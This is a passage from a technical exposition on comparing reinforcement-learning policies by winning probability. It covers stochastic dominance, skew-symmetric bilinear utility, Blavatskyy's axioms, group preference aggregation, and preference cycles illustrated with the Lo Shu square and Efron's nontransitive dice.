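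If neither policy dominates the other, π is more likely to exceed some threshold and π′ is more likely to exceed another. An increasing function that rises steeply at one of these thresholds and hardly at all elsewhere has a higher average under the policy that is more likely to exceed it. Each policy therefore has the higher expected return under some rescaling of outcomes, so the ranking of outcomes alone does not determine which policy is better by expected return. The winning probability can still compare the two policies because it uses the opponent's distribution as its scale.

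The definition extends to trajectories that are only partly ordered. A set of trajectories is an upper set if it contains every trajectory at least as good as one of its members. π dominates π′ if every upper set is at least as probable under π as under π′. In the previous section's example, the trajectories in which the patient survives form an upper set, with probability 0.7 under π and 0.6 under π′. Trajectory A alone is also an upper set, with probability 0 under π and 0.5 under π′. So neither policy dominates the other, although π′ beats π.

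If the draws are independent, a dominating policy is never beaten. To prove this, let g(h) be the winning probability of a single trajectory h against one run of π′:

g(h) = Σₕ′ P(h′ | π′) × s(h, h′)

The average of g over the trajectories of π is S(π, π′). If h₁ is at least as good as h₂, then by transitivity h₁ is better than everything that h₂ is better than, and everything better than h₁ is also better than h₂. So g(h₁) ≥ g(h₂). This means that for any number c, the trajectories with g(h) ≥ c form an upper set, which is at least as probable under π as under π′. The average of g is the integral, over c from 0 to 1, of the probability that g(h) ≥ c, so it is also at least as high under π as under π′. The average under π′ is S(π′, π′) = 1/2, so S(π, π′) ≥ 1/2.

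If there are finitely many possible returns and the two policies have different return distributions, a dominating policy wins. Let g′ be the winning probability of a single return against one run of π, just as g is its winning probability against one run of π′. By reciprocity, the average of g′, like that of g, is higher under π than under π′ by S(π, π′) − 1/2. The sum g + g′ rises strictly from each return that can occur to the next, so if π dominates, the average of the sum is strictly higher under π, and S(π, π′) > 1/2.

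When draws are paired, a policy can stochastically dominate another and still lose to it more often than it wins. For example, on three equally common types of case, π might achieve 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 while π′ achieves 2, 3 and 1. Policy π dominates because each of its outcomes, ranked from lowest to highest, exceeds the corresponding outcome of π′. But when both policies face the same case, π′ wins two times out of three. With independent draws, π wins in six of the nine equally likely pairs.

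One policy can beat another without dominating it, even when the draws are independent. The policy that always earns 1 beats the policy with a 49 per cent chance of 100, but does not dominate it, because only the second policy can earn more than 1. Even a winning probability close to 1 does not imply dominance. The cold remedy beats no treatment 99 per cent of the time, but it is the only option that kills anyone. Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, but it is transitive, unlike the relation "beats". If A is at least as likely as B to earn more than any given amount, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.

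### Utility for pairs of outcomes

Expected utility and the winning probability are both special cases of skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed SSB utility in *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982), and in a later overview he credits Kreweras with first describing the representation in 1961. It gives each pair of outcomes a score φ(x, y), with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), and averages the scores over independent draws of x from a distribution p and y from a distribution q. The distribution p is better than q if the average is positive. Setting φ(x, y) to u(x) − u(y) gives expected utility, and setting it to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie gives the margin. The table compares three choices of φ on two examples. In each example, one policy has a certain outcome and the other might earn more but otherwise earns nothing. A positive figure favours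 the certain outcome.

| Score when x is greater than y | Sure 1 against a 49% chance of 100 | Sure 4 against a 35% chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| x − y | −48 | 0.50 |
| (x − y)² | −4,801.98 | −2.20 |

In the last cell, the sure 4 wins by 4 with probability 0.65 and loses by 6 with probability 0.35, so its squared score is 0.65 × 16 − 0.35 × 36 = −2.2. The gamble ranks higher even though its average return is only 3.5, because squaring gives disproportionate weight to the larger margin.

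Such scores lead to regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982. In this theory, people consider how a result will compare with what they could have had. Its key assumption, regret aversion, is that φ(x, z) exceeds φ(x, y) + φ(y, z) whenever x is better than y and y is better than z. This means one large regret outweighs two smaller ones that add up to the same difference. The squared score satisfies this condition. For results of 10, 4 and 0, the left side is 100 and the right side is 36 + 16 = 52. With expected utility, the two sides are always equal. With the winning probability, they are 1 and 2, so the inequality is reversed, and Blavatskyy describes the rule as a simplified mirror image of regret theory.

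*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* points out that SSB utility and regret theory coincide for independent draws. In *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Fishburn and LaValle (1987) apply φ within each state of the world and average over the states, which corresponds to paired draws.

Expected utility and the winning probability rank policies the same way when there are only two levels of outcome. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, then u(x) − u(y) is 1, −1 or 0, the same values that the margin gives to a win, a loss or a tie. Both criteria therefore favor the policy with the higher survival rate. With a third level they can disagree, as the example with outcomes of 0, 1 and 100 shows.

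*Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* (Nakamura, 2000) states the three axioms from which Fishburn derived SSB utility. Continuity requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Total convexity requires, among other things, that if p is better than both q and r, it is also better than any mixture of them. Symmetry applies when p is better than q, q is better than r, p is better than r, and q is exactly as good as an even chance of p or r. In that case, if a chance λ of p and 1 − λ of r is as good as an even chance of p or q, then a chance λ of r and 1 − λ of p must be as good as an even chance of r or q. The idea is that p is better than q to the same degree that q is worse than p. Fishburn was unsure whether this was a convention or a hypothesis that experiments could test.

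The three axioms don't require transitivity. They also don't require consistency, which means that mixing two distributions with the same third one never reverses their order. Adding both requirements leads back to expected utility. In *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues use the whole family of such functions to compare policies in finite-horizon Markov decision processes.

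### Blavatskyy's axioms

Blavatskyy's working paper proposes five axioms to single out the winning probability within this family. It covers lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes ranked strictly from worst to best, so it excludes partial orders like the treatment ordering.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Leaving two lotteries unranked |
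| Continuity | If L₁ is better than L₂ and L₂ is better than L₃, some mixture of L₁ and L₃ is as good as L₂ | Treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it is acceptable |
| First-order stochastic dominance | Moving probability to better outcomes improves a lottery | Choosing a dominated lottery |
| Weak independence | If two pairs of equally good lotteries differ in proportional ways, mixing the pairs keeps them equally good | Seeking or avoiding a random choice between equally good lotteries |
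| Fanning-in | Near certainty of the best or worst outcome, differences between the other outcomes become negligible | Expected utility |

None of them requires transitivity, so the list permits cycles.

Fanning-in is the biggest difference between the rule and expected utility. Suppose patients on the first treatment die with probability p, patients on the second have a mild setback with probability q, and all others recover fully. If the draws are independent, the second treatment wins when the first patient dies, which has probability p. The first wins when its patient recovers and the second patient has a setback, which has probability (1 − p)q. The treatments are evenly matched if q = p/(1 − p), so the rule treats a 1 per cent risk of death as equivalent to a risk of about 1.01 per cent of a mild setback.

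Under expected utility, the ratio of p to q would be fixed, however small the risks. If death were a thousand times as bad as a setback, a 0.01 per cent risk of death would be as bad as a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The winning probability behaves similarly at the other end of the scale. For a patient who would otherwise almost certainly die, a 1 per cent chance of full recovery is only as good as a 1.01 per cent chance of survival with a setback. Between these extremes, a certain setback is exactly as good as an even chance of recovery or death. Blavatskyy calls fanning-in "arguably the least intuitively appealing" of his axioms.

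He concludes that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for the rule. This is true with three outcomes, but with four or more the fanning-in axiom as he writes it is too weak. It covers only lotteries that mix another outcome with the best or the worst on the whole list, so it does not fix the score between two middle outcomes. For example, with four outcomes a, b, c and d, ranked from best to worst, the better outcome in each pair could score 1, except that b scores only 1/2 against c. This scoring satisfies all five axioms but can disagree with the winning probability. If one lottery gives b for certain and the other gives a with probability 0.4 and c with probability 0.6, b wins 60 per cent of the time, but its total score is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1. Applying fanning-in to every set of three outcomes rules this out, because b is the best of b, c and d and must then score the same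 against c as against d.

Blavatskyy's *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (2006) gives a different list of axioms: solvability, convexity, symmetry and fanning-in. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* describes the first three as the SSB axioms, under the names continuity, convexity and symmetry. Completeness no longer needs its own axiom if two lotteries count as equally good whenever neither is better. Dominance doesn't need one either, because it follows once the scores are 1, 0 and −1. The working paper had already noted that symmetry could replace weak independence. The shorter list permits and forbids the same things in substance. It allows cycles, rules out a taste for or against randomising between equally good lotteries, and uses fanning-in to exclude expected utility.

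The experiments reviewed in the working paper give mixed support to these axioms as a description of human choice. In studies with lotteries on the edge of the range, about 68 per cent of subjects ranked a mixture of two lotteries between the two, as weak independence implies. Most of the others avoided mixtures. Blavatskyy attributes this imbalance to random errors, which are more likely when two options are close in value. There is evidence for fanning-in near the best and worst outcomes, but many studies find the opposite pattern in between.

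### Combining the preferences of several people

In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt reach the same kind of preference by studying group decisions. They look for a rule that combines several people's preferences over lotteries into one collective preference and meets three conditions. Pareto optimality requires the group to prefer p to q if nobody considers p worse and someone considers it better. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of lotteries over a set of alternatives to depend only on people's preferences over those lotteries. Anonymity requires everyone to count equally. Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can satisfy such conditions if collective preferences must be transitive. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and require only that preferences have an SSB representation.

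The first theorem applies when there are at least four alternatives and people may hold a sufficiently wide range of preferences. Such a rule can then exist only if every individual compares lotteries by their winning probabilities, scoring each pair of alternatives 1, 0 or −1 regardless of how strongly they prefer one to the other.

In an example from the paper, two people give three alternatives utilities between 0 and 1, and the group ranks the alternatives by total utility. The first person's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, and the second's are 1/3, 1 and 0, so the first alternative beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second alternative rises to 1/2, the second alternative wins by 3/2 to 4/3, even though each person still ranks the two in the same order. The increase reflects only how the first person compares the second alternative with mixtures of the first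 and third, and the independence condition does not allow the third alternative to affect the result.

The second theorem shows that with at least five alternatives, the group's score for a pair must be a weighted sum of the individual scores, with positive weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal. So the group prefers p to q if a randomly chosen person, shown one draw from each, is more likely to prefer the draw from p than the draw from q. This is the winning probability with C(h, h′) as the share of people who prefer h to h′. In the paper's budget example, 70 of 100 delegates prefer proposal A to B, and 45 prefer C to B. An even chance of A or C has a winning probability of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.575 against B.

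The same conditions are much harder to meet with expected utility. If individual and collective preferences must both be based on expected utility, a rule exists only when each person divides the alternatives into at most two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. With four or more alternatives, the only such rule is approval voting, which ranks alternatives by the number of people who find them acceptable.

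These theorems do not show that an individual with known utilities should ignore those utilities. The independence condition excludes information about strength of preference, so anyone who thinks a group should weigh how strongly its members feel has a reason to reject it. The condition also applies only to sets that contain every lottery over some group of alternatives. Brandl and Brandt note that their rule violates a stronger version that covers every convex set of lotteries. The available policies may not form a set of the kind the theorems assume, because an environment may make some distributions over trajectories impossible to produce.

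## Preference cycles among policies

Even if π₁ beats π₂ and π₂ beats π₃, policy π₃ can still beat π₁. Every policy in such a cycle loses to another, so the relation does not identify a best policy among them. Cycles can occur even when a judge can rank all trajectories from worst to best without ties.

### A cycle with nine outcomes

Munos and colleagues give an example with nine outcomes, ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). A policy chooses once among three actions, each of which leads to one of three outcomes with equal probability. Policy π₁ chooses the action that leads to 2, 4 or 9; π₂ chooses the one that leads to 1, 6 or 8; and π₃ chooses the one that leads to 3, 5 or 7. Any two policies have nine equally likely pairs of outcomes.

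| Comparison | Pairs won with each outcome | Pairs won in total |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ against π₂ | one with 2, one with 4, three with 9 | 5 of 9 |
| π₂ against π₃ | none with 1, two with 6, three with 8 | 5 of 9 |
| π₃ against π₁ | one with 3, two with 5, two with 7 | 5 of 9 |

So π₁ beats π₂, π₂ beats π₃ and π₃ beats π₁, each with a winning probability of 5/9, or about 0.56.

All three policies have an average rank of 5, so if the ranks were returns, their expected returns would be equal. With other returns, one policy would usually have the highest expected return. For example, if the best outcome had a return of 12 instead of 9, π₁ would have the highest expected return, at 6. The cycle would remain, because the order of the outcomes would be the same.

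*Meta-intransitive Systems of Independent Random Variables and Fractals* (2024) points out that these numbers come from the Lo Shu, an ancient Chinese magic square. The three sets above are its rows, and their averages are equal because each row adds up to 15. Its columns (1, 5, 9; 2, 6, 7; and 3, 4, 8) also form a cycle with winning probabilities of 5/9. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) traces the column version to a paper by Moon and Moser.

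### Why the order of trajectories does not carry over

Suppose all three policies run once, independently. There are 27 equally likely triples of outcomes, and each triple has a best, a middle and a worst outcome. The statements that π₁ does better than π₂, π₂ does better than π₃, and π₃ does better than π₁ therefore can't all be true or all be false in the same triple. Two are true in 18 of the triples and one is true in the other 9. That makes 45 true statements, 15 for each comparison, so each statement is true with probability 15/27, or 5/9.

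The cycle appears because different triples support different comparisons, though no single triple contains a cycle. Both "π₁ does better than π₂" and "π₂ does better than π₃" are true in only five triples, those in which π₁ gets 9 and π₂ gets either 8, or 6 when π₃ gets less than 6. By transitivity, π₁ also does better than π₃ in these five. That inference doesn't apply to the other 22 triples, and π₃ does better than π₁ in 15 of them.

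Busa-Fekete and colleagues name cycles as the main reason why comparing probabilities does not by itself produce a ranking of policies.

Incomparable trajectories can also create cycles. In the treatment example, A is better than B, C is incomparable with both, and all three are better than D, the patient's death. Suppose each of three policies leads to one fixed outcome if the patient survives.

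| Policy | Outcome for survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| π_B | B | 0.8 |
| π_C | C | 0.7 |
| π_A | A | 0.6 |

Since C is incomparable with A and B, only survival counts in comparisons with π_C. Policy π_B does better than π_C with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and worse with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Policy π_C does better than π_A with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and worse with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Policy π_A does better than π_B whenever its own patient survives, which has probability 0.6, and worse with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The winning probabilities are therefore 0.55 for π_B against π_C, 0.55 for π_C against π_A, and 0.64 for π_A against π_B. This is a cycle, and in it π_A beats π_B even though π_A has the lowest survival rate and π_B has the highest.

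This cycle depends on leaving C unranked. If C were at least as good as A, π_C would beat both other policies. If C were worse than A, π_A would beat both, wherever C ranked relative to B. The example has no best policy because probabilistic dominance treats incomparable trajectories as equivalent, which Weng calls a minor issue.

### Cycles between the trajectories themselves

In the examples so far, only the preferences between policies have cycles. Preferences between trajectories can also be cyclic if they combine the views of several judges. Munos and colleagues show this by using the same nine numbers as the scores that three people give to three responses by a language model.

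| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each person ranks the responses consistently, but two of the three people prefer Response 1 to Response 2, two prefer Response 2 to Response 3, and two prefer Response 3 to Response 1. A randomly chosen person therefore agrees with each of these preferences with probability 2/3. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. Three policies that each always give a different one of these responses form a cycle, even though none of the policies is random.

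If each row stands for a group of people, the cycle lasts as long as every group makes up less than half of the population. This is because each preference in the cycle has only one group against it. For example, only people like Person 2 prefer Response 2 to Response 1.

In a more robust example from the same paper, one type of person prefers Response 2 to Response 1, another prefers Response 1 to Response 3, and a third prefers Response 3 to Response 2. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. If a type makes up a share w of the population, the response it prefers wins that comparison with probability w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2, which is above one half for any positive w. With shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the winning probabilities are 0.95, 0.525 and 0.525, so even a tiny minority can sustain the cycle when everyone else is indifferent about that pair.

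A single judge can have cyclic preferences too. If the rows of the table stand for tumour size, toxicity and cost instead of people, with higher scores for better results, a doctor who prefers whichever trajectory is better on at least two of the three criteria will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If three policies each always produce a different one of these trajectories, each policy beats the next in the cycle with probability 1. Pareto dominance avoids the cycle because it requires the preferred trajectory to be no worse on any criterion, but it leaves all three trajectories incomparable.

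Comparing individual trajectories can show where a cycle among policies comes from. If the judge's preferences between trajectories contain no cycle, the cycle among policies comes from chance in the outcomes, possibly together with incomparability. If three trajectories form a cycle, three policies that each always produce a different one of them can form a cycle too.

### How strong a cycle can be

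In a cycle of three policies, each policy can beat the next with probability greater than 5/9. Suppose higher numbers are better. Policy X always gives 2, policy Y gives 1 with probability p and 4 otherwise, and policy Z gives 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

- X beats Y when Y gives 1, which has probability p.
- Z beats X when Z gives 3, which also has probability p.
- Y beats Z when Y gives 4, or when Y gives 1 and Z gives 0. This has probability (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p².

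All three win probabilities are above one half when p is between 0.5 and about 0.707. Raising p increases the win probabilities of X and Z but lowers that of Y. The smallest of the three is maximized when 1 − p² = p, which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

No other choice of three independent policies can do better if a single ranking covers all trajectories. The case where one policy always has the same outcome, as X does, shows part of the reason. Let x be the probability that X beats Y, and z the probability that Z beats X. Since X's outcome is always 2, Y is below 2 with probability x, and Z is above 2 with probability z. If the runs are independent, both happen with probability xz, and Z then beats Y. So Y can beat Z with probability at most 1 − xz.

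A similar limit holds when no outcome is certain. Take the three winning probabilities in the direction of the cycle, S(π₁, π₂), S(π₂, π₃) and S(π₃, π₁), and call them α, β and γ from smallest to largest. They must satisfy

α + βγ ≤ 1

The same must be true in the opposite direction, where the probabilities are 1 − γ, 1 − β and 1 − α:

(1 − γ) + (1 − β)(1 − α) ≤ 1

Vuksanovic and Hildebrand credit this result to Trybula and, independently, to Suck. The two inequalities are also sufficient, so independent random variables can produce any three probabilities that satisfy both. In a cycle, α, β and γ are all above one half, so the second inequality holds automatically. De Schuymer (2005), in *Comparison of Random Variables from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, calls satisfying both inequalities dice-transitivity. He also shows that three dice with a fairly simple arrangement of numbers can produce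 any rational probabilities with this property.

| Example | α | β | γ | α + βγ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes, independent runs | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.864 |
| X, Y and Z with p = 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1 |
| Three people judging three responses | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.111 |

The nine-outcome example satisfies the condition by a margin, and X, Y and Z meet it with equality. The three people violate it, so independent runs and a single ranking of trajectories could not produce their winning probabilities. Since β and γ are at least as large as α, the condition implies α + α² ≤ 1, and therefore α ≤ 0.618. If runs are independent and every winning probability in a cycle of three policies is clearly above 0.618, a consistent ranking of trajectories cannot by itself explain the cycle. A weaker cycle does not show that the ranking was consistent, because disagreement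 among judges can also produce weak cycles.

The limit of 0.618 applies only to the weakest link of the cycle, and one of the other links can be almost certain. Suppose policy X always gives 2, Y gives 1 with probability 0.51 and 4 otherwise, and Z gives 3 with probability 0.96 and 0 otherwise. These policies form a cycle in which Z beats X with probability 0.96, X beats Y with probability 0.51, and Y beats Z with probability 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.04, or about 0.51.

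A cycle of three policies is impossible if two of the wins in it are likely enough. If π₁ beats π₂ and π₂ beats π₃, each with probability above 0.707, the product of the two probabilities is above one half. Under the condition, π₃ then beats π₁ with probability less than one half.

### Longer cycles

Four policies can form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. The best-known example is a set of four dice that Bradley Efron invented in the 1960s.

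| Die | Faces | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | E₂ |
| E₂ | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | E₃ |
| E₃ | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | E₄ |
| E₄ | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | E₁ |

Without E₃, this is the example of X, Y and Z with p = 2/3, where E₁, E₂ and E₄ replace X, Y and Z respectively. E₁ beats E₂ and E₄ beats E₁ with probability 2/3 each, but E₂ beats E₄ with probability only 5/9. Adding E₃ replaces this weaker step in the cycle with two stronger ones, because E₂ beats E₃ and E₃ beats E₄ with probability 2/3 each.

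Adding more policies raises the limit further, but by less each time. For a cycle of n independent policies, the weakest link can be at most

1 − 1/(4cos²(π/(n + 2)))

where π is the number 3.14159…, not a policy. According to Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, Steinhaus, Trybula, Chang and Usiskin studied these limits in the 1960s. They found the first few values and showed that the values approach 3/4 as n grows. Rooney (2025), in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, credits the closed formula to Bogdanov (2010) and Komisarski (2021), who proved it independently.

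| Number of policies | Highest possible weakest link, independent runs | Highest possible weakest link, dependent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.707 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.900 |
| no limit | approaches 0.750 | approaches 1 |

Fair dice, whose faces all have the same probability, can reach these limits or come arbitrarily close to them. Hur and Kim had conjectured that the winning probability in a cycle of three fair dice could not exceed 1/2 + 1/9, or about 0.611. Rooney reports that five mathematicians disproved this in 2024 by constructing such a cycle for every rational probability above 1/2 and up to 0.618, and he extends their result to any number of dice. Fair dice always have rational winning probabilities, and the limit is rational only for n = 4. Efron's dice therefore reach their limit exactly, while fair dice in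 cycles of any other length can only come arbitrarily close. *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (2026) covers cycles in which every link has the smallest winning probability above 1/2 that dice with a given number of faces allow.

When there are four or more policies, checking every set of three does not catch every impossible set of winning probabilities. For example, if the runs are independent and one ranking covers all outcomes, four policies cannot form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.7, because at least one of the four probabilities must be 2/3 or less. But if policies on opposite sides of the cycle are evenly matched, every set of three passes the check. Its probabilities in one direction are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.99, which is below the dice-transitivity limit of 1. De Schuymer proves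 that dice-transitivity does not fully describe sets of four dice, and reports several failed attempts to find a condition that does.

### Dependent runs

The limits are looser if the runs depend on one another. Suppose all n policies face the same case, and a single ranking covers the outcomes. A ranking cannot go in a circle, so at most n − 1 of the cycle's n links can hold in any one case. The links' winning probabilities therefore average at most (n − 1)/n, and the weakest cannot be higher than that. The shifted ranks in the earlier discussion of paired draws reach this limit.

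How runs are paired can strengthen a cycle or remove it. In the nine-outcome example, suppose the three policies' worst outcomes occur together in one case, their middle outcomes in another, and their best outcomes in the third. The cases are then (2, 1, 3), (4, 6, 5) and (9, 8, 7) for π₁, π₂ and π₃, the same numbers as the rows of the table with three people. The winning probabilities rise from 5/9 to 2/3.

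Now suppose that each comparison pairs each policy's worst outcome with the other's best, and the two middle outcomes with each other. The policy with the better middle outcome wins that pair. It also wins when its best outcome is paired with the other's worst, so it wins at least two times out of three. The middle outcomes are 4 for π₁, 6 for π₂ and 5 for π₃, so π₂ beats both other policies, π₃ beats π₁, and there is no cycle. Only two policies at a time can be paired this way.

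De Schuymer shows that when one policy's good outcomes coincide with another's good outcomes, the only general restriction on three policies is that S(π₁, π₃) is at least S(π₁, π₂) + S(π₂, π₃) − 1. This allows cycles in which each policy beats the next with probability as high as 2/3. The restriction is much stronger when one policy's good outcomes coincide with another's bad outcomes. In that case, if π₁ beats π₂ and π₂ beats π₃, then π₁ beats π₃ with a probability at least as high as the lower of those two probabilities, which rules out cycles.

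### How often random dice form a cycle

Whether cycles are common depends on how the policies are chosen. Mathematicians have mostly studied this question with random dice, which correspond to policies with a finite number of equally likely outcomes. In *Intransitive Dice* (2013), Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues consider dice with n faces whose numbers lie between 1 and n and have the same average as those of an ordinary die. For n = 4 there are only five:

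(1, 2, 3, 4), (2, 2, 3, 3), (1, 1, 4, 4), (2, 2, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 3, 3)

The die (1, 1, 4, 4) beats (1, 3, 3, 3) by eight pairs of faces to six, (1, 3, 3, 3) beats (2, 2, 2, 4) by nine to seven, and (2, 2, 2, 4) beats (1, 1, 4, 4) by eight to six. Of the ten sets of three that five dice form, one is this cycle, one has a clear ranking, and eight contain ties.

Ties become less important as the number of faces grows. For n = 7, about 14.9 per cent of sets of three dice form cycles. From simulations with larger dice, Conrey and colleagues conjectured that the share approaches one quarter. Three dice without ties have eight possible patterns of wins, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. One quarter is therefore the share expected if three coin tosses decided the comparisons. If the conjecture holds, knowing that one die beats a second, and that the second beats a third, would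 give almost no information about how the first does against the third.

Polymath (2022), in *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive*, proved the corresponding result for a slightly different way of choosing dice. Polymath is the collective name of the mathematicians who worked on the problem in an open online collaboration. They chose a sequence of faces at random, so a die whose faces can be ordered in more ways comes up more often. For n = 4, the die (1, 2, 3, 4) has 24 orderings, while (1, 3, 3, 3) has four. Three independent choices give the cycle with probability 6/125, or 4.8 per cent, if all five dice are equally likely, but 0.7 per cent if all 44 sequences are equally likely. For large n, however, the probability of a cycle with random sequences also approaches one quarter.

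No large set of policies can have a higher share of cycles than this. If there are no ties, any three policies that do not form a cycle include exactly one that beats both others. A policy that beats d others is that winner in d(d − 1)/2 sets of three, so the number of sets without a cycle is smallest when every policy beats the same number of others. With 101 policies that each beat 50, 101 × 1,225 = 123,725 of the 166,650 sets of three are not cycles. The remaining 25.8 per cent are cycles, and this maximum falls towards 25 per cent as the number of policies grows. Polymath's proof uses the same connection, showing that almost every random die beats about half of the others, which implies that about a quarter of all sets of three are cycles.

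Four dice contain four sets of three, so the average number of three-dice cycles approaches one as the number of faces grows. Four dice can contain at most two such cycles, so at least half of all random sets of four many-sided dice contain one. Conrey and colleagues also conjectured that every pattern of wins among four or more dice would be equally likely. Polymath note that later work disproved this for dice with real numbers on their faces, where a complete ranking of four dice is more likely than the conjecture predicts (24 of 64 patterns, or 3/8).

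These results depend on giving all the dice the same average. If the faces add up to different totals, the die with the highest total is likely to beat the others, so cycles are probably rare, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Roll Dice and Get Rock Paper Scissors* (2023). Polymath report that the simulations by Conrey and colleagues were surprisingly sensitive to how the dice were chosen, and that the conjecture appeared to be false for most other ways of choosing them.

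An example is a set of dice whose faces are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with no condition on their total. *A Central Limit Theorem for intransitive dice* (2023) deals with dice of this general type. A face with the value 0.7 beats about 70 per cent of the faces on another large die, so a die's winning probability is roughly 1/2 plus its own average minus the other die's average. With 100 faces per die, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.041, while the part of the winning probability that the averages do not explain has a standard deviation of only about 0.003. Averages cannot form a cycle, so cycles are possible only when the averages are very close, and they become rarer as the number of faces grows. Requiring equal totals removes the difference between the averages and leaves only the small remainder, which produces the cycles.

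Vuksanovic and Hildebrand choose the winning probabilities at random instead of the dice. Three numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 are all above one half with probability 12.5 per cent. The probability that they can also be the winning probabilities of a cycle of independent random variables is only 1.1 per cent, because most such triples violate dice-transitivity.

None of these figures is an estimate for policies in general. Policies in a real set usually differ in overall quality, like dice with different totals, which makes cycles less likely. If a selection process has already removed the weaker policies, the rest may be more like dice with equal totals, and cycles may be more common among them than in the original set.

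## Conditions that rule out cycles or guarantee a best policy

A cycle prevents a complete ranking, but the set of policies may still contain a best one. For example, a fourth policy that always produces outcome 7 would beat all three policies in the nine-outcome cycle, with probability 2/3 against π₁ and π₂ and 5/6 against π₃. A policy that no other policy in the set beats is a Condorcet winner. Some authors use the term only for a policy that beats all the others, without any draws.

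A policy that always produces x is a Condorcet winner if every rival is at least as likely to do worse than x as to do better. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) gives the same test in a study of voting rules that choose by lottery.

A finite set of policies without cycles contains a Condorcet winner. We can find one by starting with any policy and repeatedly moving to a policy that beats the current one. Without cycles, this search never returns to an earlier policy, so it must eventually reach a policy that no other policy beats. An infinite set may have no Condorcet winner even without cycles. For example, if the set consists of one policy for each number x below 1, and that policy always earns x, then every policy loses to one with a slightly higher x.

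### Certain outcomes and outcomes of two kinds

If the starting state is fixed and the environment and all policies are deterministic, each policy produces only one trajectory. The winning probability is then 0, 1/2 or 1, and the policies have the same order as their trajectories. A total preorder of trajectories therefore gives a total preorder of policies. If some trajectories are incomparable, "beats" still has no cycles, but it no longer gives a ranking, as with "always C" in the treatment example.

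Cycles are also impossible if every run is either a success or a failure and nothing else matters. If π succeeds with probability p and π′ with probability p′,

φ(π, π′) = p(1 − p′) − p′(1 − p) = p − p′

If all successes count the same, the policy with the higher success rate wins. The policies π_A, π_B and π_C in the previous section formed a cycle because the survivors' toxicity and tumour size also mattered.

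### Normally distributed returns

Suppose two policies have independent, normally distributed returns with means m and m′ and variances v and v′. The difference between the returns is also normally distributed, with mean m − m′ and variance v + v′. Hence

S(π, π′) = Φ((m − m′) / √(v + v′))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below x. This is above 1/2 exactly when m is greater than m′, so the policies are in the order of their means. The variances only affect how often the better policy wins. With means of 10 and 9, S is 0.76 if both variances are 1, and 0.53 if both are 100.

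A similar argument works for any symmetric distributions. The difference between two independent symmetric returns is symmetric around the difference between their centres, so a policy can only beat another if its centre is higher. The result still holds if the same increasing transformation is applied to all the returns, because S depends only on their order. For example, if the logarithms of the returns are normally distributed, the policy with the higher median wins, even if the other has a higher average because of a few very large returns.

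Busa-Fekete and colleagues rely on this symmetry in an experiment that compares their method with one based on average returns. They also use policies whose return is a constant between 0 and 1, different for each policy, plus either 0 or 1. In a footnote they claim that the means and the winning probabilities give the same order in this case too. That is true in their experiment, where every policy has an even chance of the higher outcome, but it need not hold if these chances differ.

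| Policy | Lower outcome | Higher outcome | Chance of the higher outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| L | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| M | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

L loses to K only when L gets its lower outcome and K gets its higher one, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. So L beats K with probability 0.55, and M beats L with probability 0.55 for the same reason. But K beats M with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which completes a cycle.

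The sum of many small, independent rewards is often close to normally distributed, so cycles are unlikely among policies whose mean returns clearly differ. But if the means are almost equal, small departures from the normal distribution can decide which policy wins, as they do for dice whose faces have equal totals.

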